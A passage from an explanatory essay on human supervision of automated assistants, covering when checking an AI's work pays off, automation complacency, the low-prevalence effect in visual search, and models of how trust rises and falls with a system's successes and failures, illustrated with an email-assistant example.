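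Aerossurance also reports that Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed asking whether the person perceived the risk and whether they chose to accept it, instead of talking about complacency. The inattentive email user may have perceived the risk correctly and accepted it, while the track workers seem not to have perceived it.

### What the user has to know

The case for checking less depends on the user knowing p for the region, recognising which region a message belongs to, knowing L, and noticing any change in p. If any of these conditions is not met, a user can follow the rule perfectly and still check too little.

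A user who knows only the system's average error rate may check too much or too little. The email assistant's overall error rate is 2.05%, which would make an inattentive check worth about 37 seconds. If a check takes 10 seconds, a user relying on that figure will check all 900 routine messages, even though checking them isn't worthwhile. If a check takes a minute, they will check nothing, including the rare messages on which a check would save 12 minutes. In practice, most users don't know even the average, and a long run of correctly handled newsletters is little evidence that the assistant will handle a lawyer's letter correctly. Someone who assumes that the routine error rate applies everywhere will skip the 20 rare messages too, and lose the roughly four hours that checking them would save.

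A user who knows all three error rates still has to sort the messages correctly. Suppose that half of the rare messages (ten of them) look routine, as a supplier's notice of new bank details might if it arrives with the monthly invoice. The user then skips 910 messages, which contain 8.5 expected errors instead of 4.5. The error rate among these messages is 0.93%, so an inattentive check of one saves 16.8 seconds, and the user should check them all instead of skipping them.

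This sorting would be easier if the system flagged its own doubtful cases. *The Checking Problem* advises firms to ask vendors how accurate a tool is and also whether it can detect its own errors, because that determines how much staff have to review. But flags won't catch errors the system makes with high confidence, such as a permission checker wrongly predicting that the user has consented.

The loss is often harder to estimate than the error rate, because a few bad cases can account for most of it. If one routine error in a hundred wastes 100 hours and the others waste one hour each, the average loss is about two hours. An inattentive check of routine mail then saves about 18 seconds, twice the earlier figure, and is worth making. A user who has seen only the one-hour errors won't know that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when the consequences of missing a defect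 in a code change feel remote, a shallow review is the rational response even for someone who means to be careful. It also cites experiments in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more salient. But a consequence that feels remote may still be large, so a review that is reasonable given the reviewer's beliefs can be far too shallow.

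How much checking is reasonable also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the email user is an employee, and an error wastes an hour of the firm's time but only 20 minutes of the employee's. A routine 10-second check then saves an attentive employee 5.4 seconds on average, so they have reason to stop checking, even though each check saves the firm 16.2 seconds. Huang and colleagues show that workers can rationally hand over too much and check too little from their employer's point of view, even when they understand the system's accuracy perfectly. More information about the error rate wouldn't change the employee's behaviour in that case.

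The rule also averages over outcomes, so a 1% chance of losing 100 hours counts the same as losing one hour for certain. A small business that couldn't survive the larger loss would have good reason to check more than the rule recommends.

The last premise is the hardest to satisfy for someone who has stopped checking. Suppose an update raises the error rate on routine mail from 0.5% to 5%. An inattentive check now saves 90 seconds, and leaving 900 messages unchecked lets through 45 errors instead of 4.5. The user, who no longer reads those messages, learns about the errors only when a client complains or a bill goes unpaid.

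Occasional spot checks would warn them sooner. An inattentive user who checks one routine message in 20, or 45 out of 900, has a 68% chance of catching at least one error after the update, compared with 11% before it. Each check takes 10 seconds and saves 9 on average, so it isn't worthwhile on its own. But all 45 checks add a net total of only 45 seconds, which is very little time for a fair chance of noticing a tenfold rise in errors.

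The result of a check is valuable only if it could change what the user does next. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested seven AI models on 74 invented scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Paying was the best choice in 42 scenarios and a waste in the other 32, often because no result could have changed the decision. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models paid for it. Spot checks of routine mail would be a similar waste for a user who would leave the rest unchecked even after finding several errors.

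## Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

In experiments, people often catch a smaller share of a system's errors when the system is more reliable, partly because they check less often and partly because they notice less when they do check. The catch rate is the share of a system's errors that the user notices in time, so it is lowered both by errors the user never checked and by errors the user checked but missed. The cost rule leaves out the second effect because it treats d, the chance that a check catches an error, as independent of how common errors are.

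### Watching dials in a flight simulator

In the classic experiment, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults did two tasks by hand on a simulated flight display. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. Meanwhile, a program monitored four dials, on which 16 malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the program detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the program fixed it within four seconds. When the program missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

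The program's reliability stayed constant for one group. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of these people and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the program was imperfect and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

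In the first ten minutes the two groups did about equally well. The group with varying reliability then improved, and after the fourth block it caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the program missed. The catch rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the program off, so participants had to find every malfunction themselves. The group with constant reliability improved but still did worse than the other group.

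Within the constant group, people whose program missed seven malfunctions in every block caught about the same share as people whose program missed two, and the difference was not significant. This seems to contradict the idea that rare errors are harder to catch, but the experiment split 24 people into four groups and could easily have been too small to detect a moderate difference. Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

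*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested reliability levels closer to those of real equipment. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and in one experiment they had to spot a single failure over three sessions. They monitored the displays less well when the system was more reliable, as they gained experience, and when the displays were more mentally demanding.

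Participants trusted the more reliable systems more. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind that paper, adds that people who reported more trust in automation were worse monitors overall. But people can miss errors without reporting unusual trust. *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* tested people on a simulated monitor of babies' heart rates. When the monitor gave only one wrong alert, no participant rejected that alert, yet their trust ratings were no different from those of people with a less reliable monitor.

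### Why constant reliability may lull people

Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted the difference between their groups from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and each similar encounter reinforces that attitude. On this account, the constant group decided early how good the program was and stopped reconsidering, while the varying group never formed a stable impression.

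The counts of missed malfunctions don't support the simpler explanation that the varying group did better because it had practice during spells with many failures. Over the ten blocks before the program was off, people whose program had constant low reliability had 70 malfunctions to find that the program had missed, and people whose program varied in reliability had 45. The constant-low group caught a smaller share despite having more practice.

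An email assistant's accuracy varies too, by kind of message, but the kinds arrive mixed together, so there are no distinct good and bad periods. A user who doesn't sort the messages sees about two errors in every hundred, week after week, which is much closer to the constant condition. If Langer's idea is right, that user will form a view of the assistant from the newsletters and keep it when the lawyer's letter arrives. They may also be slow to revise that view if an update makes the assistant worse, as the constant group was slow to recover when its program stopped working.

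This is an extrapolation, because nobody in the simulator used a program that was 98% accurate. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides some support. In that study, people sorted shapes with suggestions from computer aids that differed in reliability. Reliability affected people's performance when each aid appeared in a separate session. It had less effect when the experimenters mixed the aids at random, apparently because people found it harder to learn how reliable each one was.

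### Attention that goes elsewhere

One reason people miss errors is that they are paying attention to something else. This fits the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which whether a system's reliability was constant or varied affected monitoring only when people had several tasks. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes, while people who had only the dials to watch detected failures very efficiently. In eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues review, people who missed automation errors had also looked less at the part of the screen that displayed the automated process.

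It is less clear where the attention goes. If the constant group had moved its attention to the joystick and fuel tasks, it should have done better at them, but it didn't. The extra attention may have been too slight to affect the scores, or it may not have gone to anything useful. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, favour the second possibility. They cite a simulator study in which Casner and Schooler asked pilots at intervals during an approach what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they didn't need to interact with the system. They could have used the time to plan ahead, but tended to think about unrelated matters. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether people's minds wander because they have become complacent, or people become complacent because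 their minds wander.

A decline in vigilance is a different problem, in which the person is still trying to watch but gets worse over time at detecting infrequent signals. Many experiments have found such a decline, but it doesn't explain the simulator results very well, because the varying group improved over the same two hours. Gouraud and colleagues also cite an analysis of aviation reports that attributed 77% of incidents with suspected over-reliance to a probable failure of vigilance. Those judgements were made after the fact, and they are open to Moray and Inagaki's objection that someone must first define how much watching would have been enough.

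People supervise intent predictors in different ways, so it matters whether they miss errors because they are tired or because they have learned to expect none. Someone steering a robot arm for an hour may well tire, while someone who checks an assistant's work for five minutes a day has little time to tire but can still learn to expect no errors.

### A stricter criterion

Even someone who checks every item may miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly through visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and report whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence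 effect.

The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports miss rates of 30% in the clinic and 12% in the session. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since no patient's treatment depended on the answers in the session.

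People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is very rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from millions of searches. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players had to look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

| Search | Misses when targets were rarer | Misses when targets were more common |
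|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search | 30% (1% of trials) | 7% (50% of trials) |
| Mammograms | 30% (ordinary clinic work) | 12% (50% of cases) |
| Illegal items in a game | 73% (under 0.15% of the time) | 8% (over 1% of the time) |

The game's results suggest that catching many errors of one kind doesn't keep a person alert to errors of another kind. A user who regularly corrects misfiled newsletters could still overlook a forged notice of new bank details.

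Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing a target. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they want before they report one. Both come from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct items that the person wrongly reports):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

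The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, a user who catches 89% of an assistant's errors and wrongly questions 11% of its correct actions has a d′ of 2.5 and a c of 0. If they become stricter about what counts as an error, they might catch only 38% of errors and wrongly question only 0.25% of correct actions. Their d′ is still 2.5 because they can recognise errors as well as before, but c has risen to about 1.56 because they now act only on the obvious ones.

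Becoming stricter can be sensible. The criterion that minimises expected cost is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

where p is the share of items that are wrong. If misses and false alarms cost the same, c should be 0 when half the items are wrong and about 1.56 when 2% are, which are the two cases above. But if a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, c should be 0 even when only 2% of items are wrong. A user who loses an hour to a missed error and a minute to a false alarm therefore has no reason to become stricter at that error rate.

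The best criterion also depends on the region. Suppose a user with a d′ of 2.5 treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and judges all mail by the assistant's overall error rate of about 2%. They will catch about three of the eight errors expected among the 20 rare messages. If they recognised those messages as a separate region with a 40% error rate, the best criterion would be much looser, and they would catch about seven by using it.

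Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether the criterion or sensitivity changes when targets are rare. The criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, and sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals showed much the same shift as novices. The true shift may be smaller than this average, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. In most studies, targets appeared on 2% to 5% of trials, while errors on routine mail are rarer, at 0.5%.

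The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the expectation of finding nothing next time. Without feedback, the shift reverses in some categorization tasks, and people start to include borderline cases in a category when clear ones become scarce.

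Experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how strict email users become, because email users seldom learn whether each action was right. Some might start objecting to harmless phrases in drafts once serious mistakes are rare. But the feedback they get is misleading, because they are likely to count a wrong action as another success if they let it through and nobody complains.

Comparing an assistant's mistakes with weapons or tumours also requires care, because searchers know in advance roughly what a weapon looks like, while a wrongly archived message can look just like a rightly archived one. But users know best what they wanted, which should make a mistake easier to recognise once they have read the message.

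### Mind wandering as an alternative explanation

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, argue that the standard account overstates how much the criterion contributes to misses. They analysed data from 60 people who searched online for a T among L shapes, over 1,420 trials each. The T appeared on 10% of trials for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the trials, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. Participants weren't told whether their answers were right, so they couldn't report mind wandering to excuse an error they had just learned about.

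People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. On trials with a T, the model that best predicted accuracy included mind wandering but not how common the targets were. Dewis and colleagues were surprised by how much of the effect of rarity mind wandering seemed to explain, but they don't claim it explains all of it. They note that the best models were often only slightly better than the others, and that another analysis still found a direct effect of rarity.

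Other details of the experiment also suggest that mind wandering alone doesn't explain the effect. If wandering causes it, people's minds must wander more when targets are rare. The low-prevalence group did report more wandering on trials with a T, but there was no clear difference on trials without one, which made up 90% of that group's trials. Rarity also made people quicker to answer that no target was present, whereas wandering made them slower.

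Mind wandering led to more misses and more false alarms, as a loss of sensitivity would. Caruso and colleagues instead found a shift in criterion without a reliable loss of sensitivity, which is hard to reconcile with wandering as the main cause across all those studies. Wandering and a stricter criterion could still both contribute. A distracted user would overlook serious errors and also question correct actions, while one with a strict criterion would overlook errors and question almost nothing.

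### Stopping early and looking without seeing

People can also miss a target because they stop searching before they reach it. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory in which searchers have one threshold for identifying an item as the target and another for giving up. When targets are rare, people give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects on each trial, and *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses of rare targets to an incomplete search. An email user makes the same mistake if they read only the first two lines of a supplier's message before approving the assistant's reply, and the fifth line contains new bank details.

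People can look directly at an error and still miss it. Dewis and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which people who looked at a rare target were more likely to dismiss it than people who looked at a common one. Researchers call these "look but fail to see" errors. Merritt and colleagues report that two attempts to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen also failed. They conclude that the problem lies in attention as well as in where people look. A record that a user opened a message is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

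Motor habit may also contribute. Someone who has pressed the "nothing there" key fifty times in a row may press it again before they have finished thinking. Fleck and Mitroff tested this by letting people correct their last answer, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* points out that in later studies with harder searches, the chance to correct an answer made only a marginal difference. It helps only people who notice the target just after they respond.

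### When people rely too little on a good aid

Zhang and colleagues review several experiments that found the opposite problem, in which people underestimated an imperfect aid. In one, all the participants used an aid that was right 75% of the time, but the experimenters told some of them that it was 60% reliable, others 75% and others 90%. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% estimated it about right. One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so each error they see lowers their estimate a lot. In another experiment, people working with an aid under time pressure did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they must sometimes have overruled it when it was right.

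In Zhang's first experiment, 36 students decided whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse, with help from an aid that was right 82% of the time, an aid that was right 50% of the time, or no aid. Students gave correct answers no faster with the better aid than with no aid, and they were slower with the worse one. The analysis left out four students who were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong. Zhang and colleagues took these low scores as a sign that the students weren't making an effort, but over-reliance on the aid could also explain them, so the published results may understate how often people followed bad advice.

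The same person can rely too little on a system and still miss its errors. Zhang's participants judged every shape themselves and learned the right answer after each trial, so they saw every mistake the aid made. Email users aren't told the right answer, so they can miss mistakes. They may trust the assistant less after it botches an invitation to a dozen colleagues, yet never discover that it filed away the lawyer's letter. Studies that Zhang and colleagues cite suggest that an error on an easy task damages trust more than one on a difficult task, because it is more noticeable. If so, a mistake with a newsletter could make users more suspicious of routine mail, where checking is least useful.

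Zhang and colleagues report that people rely more on an aid under time pressure and when the task is demanding, and that a highly reliable aid improves their accuracy most when their mental workload is high. A user might therefore redo the assistant's correct work on a quiet morning and accept its mistakes on a busy afternoon, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

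## How trust grows with familiarity

People revise their trust in an automatic system as they watch it succeed and fail. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published one of the first attempts to track trust from trial to trial, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each one to automatic or manual control. They rated their trust after each of 60 trials over three days. While the pumps worked, trust rose a little. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately, and trust dropped sharply.

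A fault also continued to affect trust after the trial on which it happened. The dissertation behind this research, Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of faults spread over several trials. The model that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings therefore includes the previous level of trust. In outline:

trust now = a × previous trust + effect of the plant's output − effect of any fault

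Suppose a is 0.8 and a fault takes 20 points off someone's trust. One trial later 16 of those points are still missing, and after three trials about 10 are. Trust therefore lags behind performance, so users will trust a system too much for a while after it suddenly gets worse and too little for a while after someone repairs it.

People's use of the automatic controls depended on both their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, summarise Lee and Moray's 1994 paper as finding that people often do without automation when they trust it less than their own ability to do the task. In the dissertation, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's leaning towards manual or automatic control accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of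 the three controllers. That is a good fit, although the personal leanings account for some of it.

People's confidence in themselves can be as mistaken as their trust in a system. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe an experiment in which people trusted themselves more than an automatic aid, even though the aid's performance was based on their own and exactly equal to it. In another study they describe, a navigation aid's mistakes reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

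People who delegate whatever they feel least able to do could give the email assistant the wrong messages. A user may know exactly what to do with a newsletter but have little idea how to answer a lawyer, so they would keep the newsletters, which the assistant handles well, and hand over the lawyer's letter, which it often gets wrong. Newsletters are tedious, though, which gives users a reason to delegate them, and nobody seems to have tested which consideration has more influence.

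### Watching an assistant learn

Pattie Maes, whose group built the MIT mail clerk, thought that a learning assistant had an advantage in earning trust. Maes and Kozierok argue that an agent that starts out knowing little and slowly improves gives its user time to work out how it makes decisions. An agent that was sophisticated and independent from the first day would probably leave the user feeling that they had lost control, a worry they take from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Maes made the case again in a 1994 article on agents that reduce work and information overload, and in a 1995 interview in *Wired*, where she said, "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time."

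Users of the mail clerk could extend their trust gradually. They could set separate confidence thresholds for each type of action, with higher thresholds for actions that were harder to reverse. Someone could let the program file messages by itself months before trusting it with more important actions.

In 1993, Maes and Kozierok had tested the agents only on simulated users, so their results measure the agents' accuracy and don't show whether people's trust grew this way. Seven calendar agents worked through several months' worth of meeting requests. All seven eventually made mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones.

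*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) offers some support for the idea. The researchers observed experienced railway signallers at work for 90 minutes at a time in four British signalling centres. The signallers used software that sets routes for trains and decides which late train goes first. It doesn't announce its next choice, so they had to predict it and step in when they expected a bad one. The strongest factor in their trust was how well they understood the software, whereas in laboratory experiments it is usually how reliable the automation is. One likely reason is that safety-critical railway software is always very reliable, so there is little variation in reliability to affect trust.

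The gradual introduction that Maes had in mind is less common now. An assistant built on a language model can sort most routine mail on its first day, so its user doesn't see months of obvious mistakes that would show where it struggles.

### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a simple model of how trust changes with each success and failure. It represents a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

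trust = α / (α + β)

Before the first task, α and β reflect a person's existing attitude. Each success then adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, w_f, to β. For most of the people Guo and Yang studied, w_f was larger than w_s.

Take a new user of the email assistant with α = 4 and β = 2, for whom a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2. The assistant handles two messages correctly, botches the third and then gets two more right:

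| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 66.7% |
| Success | 5 | 2 | 71.4% |
| Success | 6 | 2 | 75.0% |
| Failure | 6 | 4 | 60.0% |
| Success | 7 | 4 | 63.6% |
| Success | 8 | 4 | 66.7% |

The failure takes away 15 points, and the user needs to see six successes in a row before trust is back at 75%.

Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce three regularities from earlier experiments. The first is continuity, meaning that trust at any moment depends on trust the moment before. The model reproduces continuity because each event only adds to the existing α or β.

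Second, failures affect trust more than successes do. In the model, this is partly because failures have a larger weight and partly because someone who already trusts the system has little room to trust it more. Even with equal weights, a failure moves trust further than a success whenever trust is above 50%.

The third regularity is stabilisation. As α and β grow, each new event changes their ratio less. If the same user sees 100 successes in a row, trust reaches 98.1%, and a failure at that point lowers it by 1.8 points instead of 15. With a system of constant reliability r, trust settles at

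r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

For the email assistant, which is right 97.95% of the time, trust across all mail settles at 96%. If the user tracked rare messages separately, trust in the assistant's handling of them would settle at about 43%. The result depends a good deal on whether people have one overall level of trust or different levels for different tasks.

### Testing the model

To test the model, Guo and Yang used data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automatic detector, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, warned them of possible threats. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model used data from the other 38 people, along with that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, to predict the remaining ratings.

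On a scale from 0 to 1, the new model's typical error (the root-mean-square error, averaged over people) was 0.072. The error was 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for another existing model. Guo and Yang had altered both of these models to use only the detector's record and not people's behaviour, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The new model was less accurate when it received ratings less often. Its error was 0.059 with a fresh rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

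The model didn't fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust much as the model predicts. "Oscillators" had trust that rose and fell far more than the detector's record would explain. "Disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people who did a similar task with a less accurate detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time.

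| Type | People | Followed the detector without checking | Checked the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 42% of trials | 51% of trials |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 18% | 78% |
| Oscillators | 14 | 40% | 54% |

The disbelievers' extra checking hurt their steering, and they did not score significantly better than other people at spotting threats. Their total score was lower than the Bayesian group's, so very low trust hurt performance even though the detector was wrong about a third of the time.

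In the Bayesian group, the average weight was 1.88 for failures and 2.21 for successes. A failure could still change trust more than a success, because these people started with fairly high trust, about 64%, which left more room for it to fall than to rise. For someone with exactly the group's average values, the first failure would lower trust by 0.33 points and the first success would raise it by 0.22.

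Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's type from seven personal characteristics, such as extraversion and neuroticism. Their method was right 70% of the time, which is no better than always guessing the largest group, since that group contained 91 of the 130 people.

People who are inclined to trust aren't necessarily careless supervisors. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of an automatic system's failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. They suggest, only as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

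### Where the tally goes wrong

People take into account what happened after a failure, whereas the Beta model counts every failure the same. Yang, Schemanske and Searle had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before. Each person first chose alone, then saw a computer's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. Wrong recommendations lowered trust more than right ones raised it. But a wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, and a right one raised it more when the person's first choice had been wrong.

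These reactions are understandable, but they lead people to misread the evidence. If the email assistant drafts a reply to the wrong client, the draft is equally good evidence about the assistant whether or not the user catches it before it is sent. But a user who reacts like the participants in this experiment will hold the mistake against the assistant mainly when the reply is sent. People who are good at catching errors may therefore underestimate how many the assistant makes.

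The model also does not account for the order of events. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, ran an experiment that tests whether order matters. They had 80 people judge whether pictures contained more orange or more blue, with advice from an automatic assistant. The assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, in steps of ten percentage points with 50 pictures at each step. Everyone learned the correct answer after every picture.

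By the end, both groups should have seen about 225 pieces of good advice and 75 of bad. For a person with the values in the worked example, the Beta model predicts that trust after the first step would be 96% in one group and 36% in the other, and that both would reach 60% by the end. But trust hardly moved in either group, and it did not change significantly as the assistant's reliability changed. People who began with the reliable assistant trusted it more throughout.

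Both groups performed better when the assistant was more reliable, and the link between reliability and performance was stronger in the group that had started with the reliable assistant. Holland and Neyedli infer that people kept relying on the advice, and that those who started with good advice relied on it more. If so, this group kept following the assistant as it became less reliable, even though they were told whenever it was wrong.

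This is one online experiment with a single trust question, and people who see a slider every ten pictures might tend to repeat their last answer. But Lee and See also report that low reliability at the start leaves trust and reliance lower even after a system improves, and that trust is more resilient if a system starts well and then gets worse. The same would follow from Langer's idea of premature commitment, which the simulator researchers used to explain why people missed the errors of a program whose reliability was constant. For the email assistant, the first few weeks, which will mostly involve newsletters, could therefore affect trust far more than their share of the evidence warrants.

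### What a run of successes proves

A run of successes is real evidence, and there is a standard way of working out how much. If a system's error rate on some kind of task is p, the chance that it handles n such tasks without an error is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. That is about 3% after 100 cases and about 1% after 300. The approximation works well once n is more than about 30.

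The bound applies only to the kind of case that made up the run. Of the first 100 messages in the email example, about 90 will be routine, 8 unusual and 2 rare. If the assistant handled all 100 correctly, the user could conclude this much about each region:

| Region | Faultless messages | 95% upper bound on error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Unusual | 8 | 31% | 10% |
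| Rare | 2 | 78% | 40% |

The whole run supports an error rate below 3% for future mail with a mix like the past one, but it provides almost no evidence about the lawyer's letter. To bring the upper bound on the error rate for rare messages below 5%, the user would have to see 59 of them handled correctly. At two per hundred, that would take nearly 3,000 messages.

Users can easily get through their first weeks without seeing an error that would warn them about rare messages. Each message has a 2% chance of being rare, and the assistant gets 40% of rare messages wrong, so these errors occur on 0.8% of all messages. The chance of seeing none in the first 100 messages is 0.992^100, or about 45%. There is a 13% chance that none of those 100 messages is rare.

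These figures assume that the user notices every error. If they catch only half of the errors they look at, the upper bound doubles to about 6/n, because the true error rate is twice the rate they notice. The chance that they notice no error on a rare message in the first 100 then rises from 45% to 67%.

### How less checking keeps trust high

The sample size, n, should include only cases that the user has checked. If the assistant deletes a thousand newsletters and the user checks none of them, those deletions provide no evidence about its accuracy. They may still increase the user's trust, because errors the user doesn't notice seem like successes.

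The Beta model gives a rough estimate of how unnoticed errors affect trust. A user who notices every error ends up with 96% trust in the email assistant. One who notices half of them and counts the rest as successes ends up at 98%. This almost equals the assistant's true accuracy, but only by coincidence, because overlooking half of the errors cancels out the double weight on each noticed error. If a user notices no errors, trust climbs towards 100% however often the assistant is wrong.

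Less checking and more trust can reinforce each other. In the last of four experiments in Lee's dissertation, people monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Lee and See point out that people may therefore watch highly trusted automation so little that their trust keeps growing despite occasional faults. The same could happen to developers who let coding agents act without approval more often as they gain experience.

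Distrust can also reinforce itself. In the pasteurisation plant, people who switched a pump to manual control no longer saw how the automatic controller performed. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust didn't fully recover when the controller became reliable again. It may also explain why operators tended to settle on either fully automatic or fully manual control. Two people with slightly different first impressions can end up with very different levels of trust, because only one of them keeps collecting evidence about the system.

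How bad this gets depends on what the user can see without relying on the system. A threat detector displays its warnings whether or not anyone follows them, so a sceptic can watch it and change their mind. Users could likewise compare each of the mail clerk's suggestions with what they were about to do. When an assistant acts on its own, people can judge it only by going back to check what it did.

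### Drivers of partly automated cars

Researchers have also studied trust in partially automated cars, which steer within the lane and keep a distance from the car in front while the driver supervises. These systems predict the road and the traffic rather than what the driver wants, so they make different kinds of mistakes from an intent predictor. But the driver has a similar job, which is to watch a system that is nearly always right and step in when it isn't.

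In the short run, trust in such cars follows the familiar pattern. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) showed people recordings of a simulated car driving through ten junctions, at some of which it braked late and hard. The first such stop lowered trust much more than later ones, and trust recovered more slowly than it had first built up. Some participants were "confident", starting with high trust and losing it slowly, and others were "skeptical". But nobody was in a moving car, and the drive was short. Most of the other experiments on trust lasted about an hour, and the pasteurisation study lasted three days, so they don't show how a driver's attention changes over weeks of use.

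Drivers may also stop watching for reasons other than trust. A driver who looks away from the road for ten seconds might trust the car completely, or might know the risk and want to read a message. The reason makes little difference to the driver's safety, but it helps predict what would bring their attention back. A frightening mistake by the car should make a trusting driver more careful, at least for a while. A driver who already knew the car could make such a mistake would learn much less from it.

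A driver whose car drifts out of its lane usually finds out within seconds, even if they had stopped watching. But an email user whose assistant has archived a lawyer's letter may not find out until the deadline in it has passed, and by then they may have counted several hundred more of the assistant's decisions as successes.

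## How trust earned on one task spreads to others

In Guo and Yang's model, a user with one overall level of trust in the email assistant settles at 96%, while a user who tracks rare messages separately has about 43% trust in it for those messages. Experiments suggest that people fall somewhere in between. When they see a system succeed or fail at one task, their trust in it also changes for other tasks, especially those that seem similar. This is a sensible way to learn about a system if similar tasks have similar error rates, but it misleads people when a task that the system does poorly looks like one it does well.

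### Two successes or two failures

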